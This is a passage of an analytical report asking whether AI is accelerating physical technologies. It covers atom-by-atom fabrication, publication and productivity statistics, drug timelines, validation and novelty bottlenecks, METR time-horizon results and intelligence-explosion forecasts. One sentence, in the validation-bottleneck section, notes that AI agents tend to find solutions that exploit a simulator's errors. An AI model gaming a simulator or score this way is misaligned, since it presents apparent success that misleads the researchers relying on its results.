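*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results depend on the tool. On bare silicon, the original tool left carbon behind only 54 percent of the time. The chemists then replaced a germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs, and the new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence and, in some cases, a stray atom left by an earlier step.

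Smalley's sticky-fingers objection looks wrong for these reactions, because the tools release the carbon at the chosen spot most of the time. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, written by supporters of cryonics who hope such tools will one day repair frozen bodies, finds substantial support for Drexler in these results. It also acknowledges that the experiments do not amount to a molecular assembler. They cover a handful of reactions on one kind of surface, so whether a general manufacturing system is feasible remains an open question. The funder Open Philanthropy has listed reaching agreement on that question as a possible goal for philanthropists.

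AI played no evident part in the carbon work, which relied on microscopy, synthetic chemistry and quantum-mechanical simulation. The money came from the Canadian government and CBN's parent, a banknote printer, rather than from the AI industry.

### Sixteen million years for a speck

A silicon cube 0.1 millimetres wide, about the smallest thing most people can see, contains roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ atoms. The table shows how long handling that many atoms would take at published speeds.

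| Method | Reported speed | Time for the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Dragging silver atoms with an STM | 42 in about an hour | 140 billion years |
| Moving atoms inside a crystal with an electron beam | 40,000 in under 40 minutes | up to 95 million years |
| Removing hydrogen from silicon with an STM | About 100 a second | 16 million years |

Only the STM work with silver puts separate atoms into a new arrangement. The hydrogen figure, from *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025), is for removing atoms. The electron beam is the newest of the three methods. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says it worked with MIT and others on algorithms that steer the beam to exact spots in a crystal at room temperature. The timing comes from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Researchers Move 10,000 Atoms in Minutes at Room Temperature*. The beam can only rearrange an existing crystal, not build an object from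 scratch, but it may be useful for making quantum devices.

The roadmap's most ambitious target is to print billions of atoms in ten hours. At one billion atoms every ten hours, the cube would still take about 57,000 years, so a single tip will never make everyday objects, however well AI controls it. Sixteen million tips, each placing 100 atoms a second, could build the cube in a year. Drexler proposed getting that many by having the machines make more machines. If one machine could copy itself, and its copies did the same, there would be more than 16 million after 24 doublings. If each machine contained a billion atoms and placed 100 a second, each doubling would take about four months, and all 24 would take less than eight years.

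Errors would stop such a machine much sooner. If each step works 93 percent of the time, a sequence of 100 steps finishes without a mistake about once in a thousand tries. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, the machine would have to average fewer than one error per million steps. CBN's 163 successes in a row are an excellent chemical result, but the true failure rate could still be almost 2 percent. Automatic inspection and repair could allow a higher error rate, and AI image recognition would help with both.

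No group has shown a machine that builds general products with atomic precision. The ribosome comes closest, since it can assemble almost any sequence of amino acids, but it makes only proteins. The laboratory experiments lack a complete working cycle, in which a machine would have to pick up raw material, add it to a three-dimensional part, check the result, correct mistakes and reload its tool, repeatedly and without human help. In CBN's carbon experiments, each tool releases its carbon once, and then the operators move to a fresh molecule. A US Department of Energy project currently writes flat patterns with one tip, and the department describes three-dimensional building as a later aim.

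### Choosing a measure of progress

Researchers in atomically precise manufacturing have not settled on a measure of progress equivalent to dollars per kilowatt-hour for batteries or transistor density for chips, and the obvious candidates favour different methods. Measuring atoms per second favours hydrogen removal, which adds nothing to an object. Measuring success per operation favours CBN's silicon tool, which also only removes atoms. Measuring the size of the largest structure would favour self-assembled DNA, and measuring the variety of possible products would favour proteins.

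Whether AI is speeding up nanotechnology depends on how progress is measured. Within a few years, AI greatly increased the share of protein binders that work. But nobody has built a desktop nanofactory, and there is no earlier trend in progress towards one to compare with, so AI could be speeding up the early research without anyone being able to show it.

A useful measure would include the size of the largest three-dimensional structure a team had built to a plan chosen in advance, the number of errors, the hours taken and how often a person had to intervene. A reasonable baseline would be CBN's X, which consists of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms, lying flat on a surface.

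## Research and productivity statistics, and why most effects would not show yet

Atomically precise manufacturing has no agreed measure of progress, but science and the economy as a whole have several, including counts of papers, citations and patents, and output per hour worked. If AI were speeding up many technologies at once, these measures might show it even where progress in single fields is hard to judge. So far the number of papers has risen sharply, and the other figures are hard to interpret. Most physical technologies also take so long to develop that products made with the help of today's AI could not have appeared by December 2026.

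### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers often develop AI methods as well as use them. A language model classified about 311,000 of the papers, or 0.75 percent, as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Its classifications agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample.

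Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

Some of this difference may arise because the study classifies anyone who has published a paper that uses AI as an AI user, and scientists who publish more have more chances to do so. Suppose half of all scientists write 2 papers and half write 10, and every paper has a 0.75 percent chance of using AI. The prolific scientists are then almost five times as likely to count as AI users. The AI users average 8.6 papers and everyone else averages 5.9, so AI users appear about 1.5 times as productive even though AI has had no effect.

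Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage, so this problem probably doesn't explain all of it. They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

The figures for team size may come closer to measuring how much AI speeds up a task. Teams that used AI averaged 5.6 members, compared with 6.9 for other teams, and junior scientists accounted for about two thirds of the difference. If both kinds of team spent equally long on a paper, the AI users would produce 1.24 times as many papers per person. Even that may overstate AI's effect, because studies based on calculations often need fewer people than laboratory studies, with or without AI.

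Much of the AI in this study is also old. The most common methods include principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. The results for the years since ChatGPT came out are preliminary.

The study's other main finding is that AI users work on a narrower range of topics. The researchers used a language model to map papers as points in a space where those on similar subjects lie close together. Random batches of AI papers were typically spread over 4.6 percent less of a distance than random batches of non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

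The most likely reason scientists who use AI crowd around the same questions is that they use it most where there is already plenty of data. This may not slow technology down, at least at first, because engineers often need a better answer to a known problem. Hao and colleagues grant that the crowding may bring practical solutions sooner. Progress would slow later if fewer people explored the subjects that lead to new kinds of technology.

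### Novelty and citations

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, tried to measure whether papers that use AI are more creative. They compared about 698,000 AI papers from 2004 to 2024 with a random sample of about 430,000 others. They measured a paper's novelty in two ways, by how rarely other papers cite the same combination of journals and by whether it introduced a phrase that a later paper reused. They combined each measure with citations and called the top tenth of papers highly creative.

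After adjusting for field, year, team size and other differences, AI papers were 5 to 12 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth, depending on the measure. The gains were larger for unusual combinations of journals than for new phrases.

Some of the gain is almost automatic. A biologist who uses image-recognition software to count cells has to cite computer scientists as well as biologists, so the paper will look novel whatever it finds. Ding and colleagues admit that this may explain much of the advantage of papers that apply existing AI tools. Papers that adapted an AI model to a new problem did better on new phrases, but researchers usually name a model they modify, and that name counts as a new phrase.

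Averages for the whole of science also hide large differences. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) argue in *AI in Science* that the benefits of AI vary by field and by stage of research. AI helps a lot with designing molecules in biology, where data are plentiful, and less with deciding which questions to ask.

### Twice as many preprints in two years

The sharpest change in the totals is on arXiv, the largest website for preprints, which are papers that researchers post before a journal has reviewed them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the site's figures for three Septembers:

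| Month | Submissions | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | – |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. If the growth lasts, it will be a clear acceleration of the trend, but only in the number of papers.

Boboris says that AI tools are contributing to the increase by making some parts of research faster and easier. Gault (2026) quotes the site's moderators complaining about "thin papers of narrow scope" and describes a rise in "salami" papers, in which researchers split one study into several articles. Since 1 October, the site has limited each person to two submissions a month.

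Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors for a large number of low-quality papers. Yet despite a cap on submissions per author, submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap can't have stopped much of the growth, so most of it probably comes from many people who each submit one or two papers. Alternatively, prolific authors may now be asking colleagues to submit for them.

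Paper counts were a poor measure of technology even before AI. From 2016 to 2024, arXiv's submissions grew by about 10 percent a year while the growth of transistor density slowed. Bloom and colleagues also found that Moore's law needed ever more researchers, which suggests that a field can employ more people and publish more papers without improving its products any faster. Much of the work that matters for technology never appears in a journal. For example, TSMC doesn't publish its manufacturing recipes, and weapons laboratories publish even less.

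AI has made the problem worse. Chesterman and Loy (2026) point out in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI makes text, images and artificial data much easier to produce, all of which can inflate a researcher's output. If writing used to take a month of a one-year study and now takes a week, the researcher can publish slightly more often, but the experiments take as long as before.

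Citations have a different weakness, because they measure how much attention a paper gets. The materials study that MIT disowned attracted prominent citations before anyone had established that its data were real. Jedlička (2026) reports in *Quo Vadis?* that AI-related publications in the natural sciences grew by more than a quarter in a year, to about 80,000 in 2025. This growth is evidence that scientists use AI, which is the weakest of the four claims about acceleration, but it doesn't show that research is getting faster.

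### Patents and output per hour

Patents are closer to products, but they appear late. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the inventor files it, so most inventions companies made with the AI models of summer 2026 will not appear in the statistics until 2028. AI also makes applications easier to write, so their number may rise for the same reason as the number of preprints. The best-known estimate of AI's effect on patents came from the disowned materials study.

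The broadest measure is labour productivity, or output per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that US nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then revised the figure to 2.4 percent (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
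| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 (revised) | 2.4% |

Productivity growth over the latest year was higher than in the 2010s but close to the average since 1947. Growth in the third quarter was much faster, at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020, but single quarters vary too much for this to mean a lot. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the year.

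Even a large rise in research productivity would barely affect national productivity statistics at first. The United States spends about 3.5 percent of its economic output on research and development, and its national accounts value most of that work by what it costs. If AI let a laboratory make twice as many discoveries for the same money, measured output would hardly change until companies sold products based on those discoveries. AI could also raise output per hour by helping accountants and call centres, without speeding up the development of any technology. The rate of productivity growth is therefore weak evidence about whether AI is accelerating technology.

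Computers had a similarly delayed effect on productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor.

### Rentosertib

The drug rentosertib shows how a fast start can shorten the whole development schedule only slightly. It is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills patients within a few years of diagnosis. The drug company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design a molecule that blocks it.

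| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The project begins |
| Early 2021 | Insilico chooses the molecule |
| Late 2021 to 2022 | First safety tests in people |
| 2023 to 2024 | Phase 2a trial with 71 patients |
| September 2026 | First patient in the Phase 3 trial |
| 2029 to 2030 | Approval, if the trial goes well |

The first step took about 18 months. Insilico says this work usually takes two and a half to four years, so AI may have saved one to two and a half years. If approval comes about ten and a half years after the project began, that saving would make the whole project 1.1 to 1.24 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Insilico chose the comparison, and nobody ran the same project without AI.

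The last date is an estimate by the trial's lead investigator, who, according to Insilico's announcement, expects approval three to four years after Phase 3 starts. The evidence from patients is promising but limited. Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025) that lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo. The highest-dose group had only 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

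Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* compares trying to speed up science with AI to widening a road when a tollbooth is causing the traffic jam. For the drug rentosertib, most of the delay is in clinical trials.

AI might help more by choosing better drugs than by choosing them faster. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI doubled that share, companies would need half as many trials per approved drug, even if each trial took as long as before. We can't tell from rentosertib whether AI does this, because it is a single drug and may still fail.

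Rentosertib is also a test of old software, because Insilico designed it between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If a company uses a 2026 model to choose a drug this year and the trials take as long as rentosertib's, that drug will reach patients in about 2035.

### Products that could not have arrived yet

AI systems that can carry out a substantial piece of research are very new. Jedlička names three well-known examples, and the papers describing them date from 2024 to 2026. January 2025 is therefore early to start expecting much help from such systems.

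The next table shows a hypothetical project in each field that began in that month. The usual times are rounded from the cases already described. The last column assumes that AI makes the whole project 1.5 times as fast, a larger speedup than most of the earlier estimates for physical technologies.

| Technology | Usual time | Finished at the usual pace | Finished 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
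| AI chip, to first use | 3 years | 2028 | 2027 |
| Chip manufacturing node | 5 to 7 years | 2030–2032 | 2028–2029 |
| New battery material | 10 years | 2035 | 2031 |
| New drug | 10 to 11 years | 2035–2036 | 2031–2032 |
| Wireless speech implant, to first long-term user | 11 years | 2036 | 2032 |
| Major US weapon | 12 years | 2037 | 2033 |
| First fusion power plant | 14 years | 2039 | 2034 |

None of these projects would have finished by December 2026, even with the speed-up, so we learn almost nothing about today's AI from the fact that no fusion plant or new battery material has arrived early.

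AI can also speed up projects that began before 2025, but only the work that remains. If a 12-year weapons programme began in January 2017 and AI doubled its pace from January 2025, the remaining four years of work would take two. The programme would finish in ten years instead of 12, an overall speed-up of 1.2 times. Average development times would therefore fall gradually, as programmes that had AI for longer replaced older ones.

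Schedules can show a speed-up before the product is finished. If AI had doubled the pace of all work since January 2025, every project already under way then would now be nearly two years ahead of plan. TSMC still expects to begin volume production of its A14 chips in 2028, as it did in April 2025. The SPARC fusion reactor is about two years behind its original schedule, and GAO's average delivery time for major weapons has gone up.

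Some of these projects might have slipped further without AI, but a general doubling of speed looks very unlikely. If AI had made work 1.1 times as fast since January 2025, each project would be only about two months further ahead, and an ordinary supplier delay could hide that gain.

### How many years of data it takes

Even after improved products reach the market, researchers may need a long time to tell a faster trend from a few lucky years. If a technology improves by an average of 20 percent a year, and single years typically differ from this average by about 10 percentage points, a 30 percent gain in one year would not be unusual.

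Averaging over several years reduces the effect of luck. If the yearly scatter is σ, the average over n years has a typical error of σ/√n. A common rule is to treat a change as real if it is at least twice this error. If AI raises the rate of improvement by Δ, the number of years needed is therefore about

n = (2σ/Δ)²

If AI raises the rate from 20 to 26 percent, Δ is 6 points and n is (2 × 10/6)², or about 11 years.

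| Rate of improvement with AI | Increase | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2 points | 100 |
| 26% | 6 points | 11 |
| 30% | 10 points | 4 |
| 40% | 20 points | 1 |

If the annual improvement rate rose from 20 to 26 percent, the technology would be about 12.7 times as good after 11 years, instead of 7.4 times. But researchers would need all 11 years of data to be reasonably sure that the trend had changed.

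The calculation is optimistic in three ways. It assumes that researchers know the old rate exactly, and that a good year doesn't make the next one more likely to be good. Researchers would also have only an even chance of a clear result after 11 years, because bad luck could still lower the average. They would need about 22 years for an 80 percent chance.

Battery prices, for example, fell by about 16 percent a year between 2010 and 2025. The last three yearly changes were falls of 20 and 8 percent and a rise of 5 percent. The average is a fall of about 8 percent, with a standard deviation of about 12 points and a standard error of about 7. If AI had doubled the old rate, prices would have fallen by about 32 percent a year, which the data clearly rule out. They don't clearly rule out a rate of 20 percent, even though prices have recently fallen more slowly than before. Three years are too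 few to estimate the standard deviation well, so the exact limits are uncertain.

TSMC's published plans allow a similar judgement in advance about chip manufacturing. Chip density has recently grown by about 7 percent a year, and the company plans gains of 6 to 8 percent a year until 2029. A doubling before then would mean that TSMC had badly underestimated its technology. AI could add one percentage point to annual growth without anyone outside the company noticing.

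A moderate change in the growth of US output per hour would be even harder to detect. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, confirming a lasting rise from 2.2 to 2.7 percent would take about 36 years. Yet after 30 years, that rise would make the economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, for the same hours of work.

We can therefore rule out large, steady effects on battery prices and transistor density over the past few years, but not moderate ones. The same test is much less useful for speech implants, which have had only a handful of users, and for major weapons, where the list of programmes changes every year.

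Researchers could find a moderate effect sooner by studying many technologies together. If AI raised the rate of improvement by 6 points in all 51 of the products and technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied, and their ups and downs were unrelated, one year of data would be more than enough. But a recession or a rise in metal prices affects many products at once. With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, the test would need a little over a year of data, compared with 11 years for a single technology. The test would work only for products that AI had already had time to improve, so for most physical technologies the first useful year of data is probably several years away.

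## Why mathematics moved first and whether other fields will follow

Until those data arrive, the best way to predict which technologies AI will speed up next is to look at where it has already helped. The eight fields differ in how researchers check results, how well they can simulate them, how much data they have, and what they must build or get approved before anyone can use the results.

| Field | Time and cost of checking a result | Simulation | Data | Materials and factories | Regulation | Strongest supported claim |
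|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Minutes to days, cheap | Not needed | Plentiful, and models can make more | None | None | Some theorems arrived much sooner; a faster trend is likely |
| Chip design | Hours to weeks on a computer, months for a first chip | Very good for logic | Plentiful but mostly private | Needed after tape-out | Little | Faster tasks, probably a slightly shorter project |
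| Chip manufacturing | About three months per wafer | Good for masks, weaker for a whole process | Plentiful but secret | Factories costing tens of billions of dollars | Mostly building permits | Faster mask calculations and process tuning |
| Fusion | Seconds on an existing machine, years and billions of dollars for a new one | Useful, unproven for new reactors | Decades from old machines, none from new ones | Magnets, special steels, tritium | Licences and grid connections | Faster theory and controller training |
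| Energy materials | Days to months for a sample, years for ageing | Good for energies, poor for disorder | Millions of calculations, far fewer experiments | Pilot lines, then large factories | Fire and grid rules | Faster prediction, synthesis and battery tests |
| Weapons | Days for an exploit, weeks for a drone, years for a submarine | Not needed for software, limited for battle | Public code, secret hardware records | None for exploits, shipyards for submarines | Procurement and testing rules | Much faster discovery of software flaws |
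| Neurotechnology | Hours on old recordings, a year or more in patients | Weak, but old recordings can stand in | Few speech volunteers, huge brain images | Durable implants, microscopes | Medical approval | Better speech decoding, far less labour in brain mapping |
| Nanotechnology | Days to weeks for proteins, about a minute per atom moved | Good for protein shape, weaker for binding | Decades of protein structures, little on placing atoms | Ordinary laboratories for proteins | Medical approval for drugs | Many more protein designs that work |

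### Quick, cheap and conclusive checks

AI has helped most where people can check a result quickly, cheaply and conclusively, as they can with a Lean proof. Meeting only one or two of these conditions is usually not enough. Calculating a crystal's energy is quick and cheap but not conclusive, since most of the predicted crystals in the arc-melting test did not form as expected. A fusion plant that powered a city would be conclusive, but it would take many years and billions of dollars to build.

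The pattern also appears within fields, where other explanations for it are weaker. Speech decoders and electrodes are used in the same patients and overseen by the same regulators. But researchers can test a new decoder on old recordings, and since 2024 decoders have improved much faster than electrodes. In nanotechnology, AI has transformed the design of proteins, which laboratories can test many at a time, but has had little effect on building solid objects atom by atom.

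Quick checks also help AI companies train their models, because reinforcement learning works best when a model's attempts can be scored automatically. This kind of training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

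Protein folding seems to be an exception. Finding the structure of a single protein in a laboratory could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting structures in 2020. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) attributes this to a huge number of possible structures to search, a clear and measurable goal, and the structures biologists had already worked out over decades. Biologists had therefore done much of the slow checking in advance. A field with a large store of good experiments can move fast even when new experiments are slow, but a company building a new kind of reactor has no such store.

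Eight cases are too few to prove the explanation, and it was easy to come up with once the results were known. AI companies may also have favoured mathematics and code because they employ many programmers and mathematicians, and because proving a famous theorem is good publicity. If this extra attention explains much of the difference, other fields could catch up once the companies turn to them.

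### The validation bottleneck

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that as AI makes new hypotheses very easy to generate, the laboratories, materials and money needed to test them become scarce. Unless those resources grow too, they write, automated ideas will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench".

Suppose a laboratory can test 100 candidate molecules a year and 1 percent of candidates work, so it finds about one a year. If AI supplies ten times as many candidates of the same quality, the laboratory still finds about one, because it can still test only 100. If AI picks better candidates, so that 10 percent of them work, it finds about ten. This helps explain why the higher hit rates in protein design have mattered more so far than GNoME's 2.2 million crystals. Kohli says DeepMind estimated that GNoME delivered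 the equivalent of 800 years of scientific progress in a day, but this estimate counts candidates before anyone has tested them. He grants that the most promising ones still need to be made and measured.

Drug development shows how validation can get more expensive even as the tools improve. Tomašev and colleagues cite "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite advances in computational design. Clinical trials are a major cause, and each new drug also has to compete with a growing list of older ones.

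AI can't avoid these tests just by studying existing data. Hospital records may show that patients who took a drug lived longer, but not that the drug was the reason. Simulations let researchers change one thing at a time, but most are approximations, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulator's errors. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations to decide which experiments are worth paying for, not to replace them.

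Time and the supply of volunteers limit some research regardless of funding. Testing a crop takes a growing season, and testing a treatment for a chronic disease takes years of follow-up. If AI designs treatments for ever smaller groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from.

But validation could get faster. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. AI might match patients to trials faster or reject drugs that are likely to fail, and robotic laboratories could run more experiments. On this account, a field will speed up when someone makes its tests cheaper, and a better model alone may do little. Expense limits mathematics too. Tomašev and colleagues note that the Navier–Stokes result took a large deployment of the most advanced models.

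### The novelty bottleneck

*The Novelty Bottleneck* locates the limit in human judgement instead. It treats a task as a list of E decisions. For some share of them, ν, the AI can't guess what the person wants, so the person has to say. The person also has to check the output, correct mistakes and divide the work into pieces. If these take c_v, c_c and c_d units of effort per decision, the total human effort is

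H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

A better AI makes the numbers in the brackets smaller, which can be very useful. But unless all four fall to zero, a task with twice as many decisions still takes twice as much human effort. The paper states that this result is built into its assumptions. The result would not hold if, for example, an AI could learn during the task and needed less and less guidance.

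The paper also estimates how much automatic checking helps. If v runs from 0 (only a person can check the work) to 1 (a computer can check all of it), effort per decision in its example is

H/E = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

When half the decisions are novel, this gives 0.57 with no automatic checking and 0.12 with full checking, so full checking cuts the person's work to about a fifth. The 0.8 is the paper's assumption about the share of errors an AI can fix by itself when it has a reliable check, so the example is an illustration, not a measurement.

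The paper, written in March, was wrong to expect AI to be mediocre at the frontier of knowledge, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's model produced most of its 377 October results from a single prompt, so people did almost nothing per proof, even though the proofs were new. The paper did allow that AI might manage without people in fields with formal checks.

Besides being easy to check, a conjecture lets a mathematician specify exactly what they want in a few lines. Most goals are harder to specify. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks an AI to spend $10,000 building an app that earns $100,000 a year. The request leaves open whether they would accept an app of doubtful legality, or one that collapses after six months. People often learn what they want only when they see a proposal, and a power plant or an implant raises thousands of such questions.

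If validation is the bottleneck, society should build more laboratories and robots, but if human judgement is, those will help less and the gains will come from AI that understands what people want. Both bottlenecks probably apply to physical technologies. *The Novelty Bottleneck* leaves out the time that experiments and construction take, which it says adds to the delay it describes.

### Software and AI research as a test

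If these accounts are right, software and AI research should also speed up early. Programmers can test code in seconds, and an AI company can measure whether a change improved its model. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect AI research to be automated before most other work for similar reasons. They add that AI companies have a strong motive to automate it and know their own work better than other people's.

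METR's November report supports this. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

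Models did much worse on METR's tasks that required judgement. When METR had them design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks and the ones models did better on belong to the same field, so differences in money or attention are unlikely to explain the contrast. But the result depends on staff opinions about a few kinds of task, and METR finds that models are also improving on work that is hard to score.

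Real work inside AI companies also seems harder for AI than the benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At a ratio of 33, a benchmark horizon of eight hours would correspond to about 15 minutes of real work. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses, but the gap is still about what one would expect if models do best on tidy tasks with clear answers.

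The best estimate for AI research as a whole is METR's assessment that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from these figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

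Anthropic had been slightly more cautious. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it said publicly in August that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two, although one of its main internal indicators implied 1.97.

A speed-up of 1.7 in AI research is larger than any estimate for a whole physical technology, but it is modest for a field where nearly all conditions favour a speed-up. One reason is that AI research also has slow experiments. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more.

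Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled although its training compute grew no faster than before. He takes this as evidence against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without faster growth in computing power. It doesn't test the milder view, which he finds more plausible, that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. Other fields may also see real gains at first and a ceiling later.

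### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, makes the most detailed case for wide acceleration. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. The amount of research AI systems could do grows at least 25-fold a year, because companies get about 2.5 times as much computing power to run models and each unit of it does about ten times as much. Forethought expects AI to match humanity's total research effort within about two decades, and perhaps much sooner. After that, combined human and AI effort would grow at a rate closer to AI's.

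The paper then estimates that making a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. This estimate allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. Even in Forethought's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches humanity's, or about 10 million-fold in ten years.

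AI researchers still have to wait for experiments. Forethought allows for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, which leaves a large margin. But this assumes that more thinking can make up for the waiting. By Amdahl's law, if experiments take a quarter of the development time and AI can't shorten them, progress can be at most four times as fast.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has several replies:

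- Progress overall is an average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine stood still.
- With so much thinking available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of working years on choosing the best experiments and analysing the results.
- Better simulations could replace many experiments, including some in chemistry and materials science.
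- AI could design robots and direct the people who build them, and the robots could then run laboratories and build more robots.

The argument from averages is the weakest of these for physical technology, because the 2026 theorems have changed almost no products, even though they may amount to decades of normal mathematical progress. The argument about experiments is stronger. Attia's battery tests, for example, finished far sooner because a model predicted how long the cells would last.

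Robots could matter most, but they are the least developed. Forethought compares the dexterity of early 2025's general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person's. It expects robots to get cheaper as more are built, just as solar panels did. For now, an AI agent running a microscope may need someone to turn the sample holder.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a narrower forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, which he calls a "compressed 21st century". He argues that much of biology's progress comes from a few powerful tools, which people were often slow to notice. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

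He also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Smaller trials would shorten recruitment, but not the years of follow-up that a slow disease requires.

Amodei's forecast and Amdahl's law are compatible. *The Novelty Bottleneck* points out that a century of progress could take about ten years if 90 percent of scientific work is routine and AI makes that part almost instant. Nobody has measured the routine share, and if it were 70 percent, the same progress would take at least 30 years.

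### Slow adoption and serial experiments

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to be much slower. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products built on them, and the use of those products. Methods can improve quickly while use spreads over decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rebuilt them around the new power source, which took decades. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower.

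This view is compatible with the mathematical results, because a proof needs no customers and a mathematician can use it without reorganising anything. When METR published its November findings, Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

*Could AI slow science?* (2025), a separate essay by the same two writers, suggests that AI might even harm science. The number of papers has grown enormously while most measures of real progress have stayed flat or fallen, which suggests that producing papers was not the bottleneck. More papers also make it harder for good ideas to get noticed. Researchers may also settle for a model that predicts well instead of looking for a better theory, much as astronomers once improved their predictions by adding circles to an Earth-centred system.

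Errors are another risk. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan reported that in 294 papers across 17 fields, information from the test data had leaked into a model's training, which made its predictions look better than they were.

The doubling of submissions to arXiv and the narrower focus of scientists who use AI both fit this argument, but neither shows that science has slowed. AI can also relieve the bottlenecks it worsens. Lean let mathematicians accept within a day a 17-million-line proof that human referees could not have read in a lifetime. Whether other fields can automate their quality control depends on how easily a computer can check their results.

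Experiments that must run in sequence are a problem for any forecast of rapid progress. Suppose a battery company needs three year-long rounds of tests, and chooses the ten options to test in each round based on the last result. It runs 30 tests over three years. If it knew all the options in advance, it could test all 1,000 combinations in one year, at about 33 times the cost. With ten rounds, there would be 10 billion combinations, too many to test on any budget. AI could help more by predicting results well enough that the company needs only two rounds.

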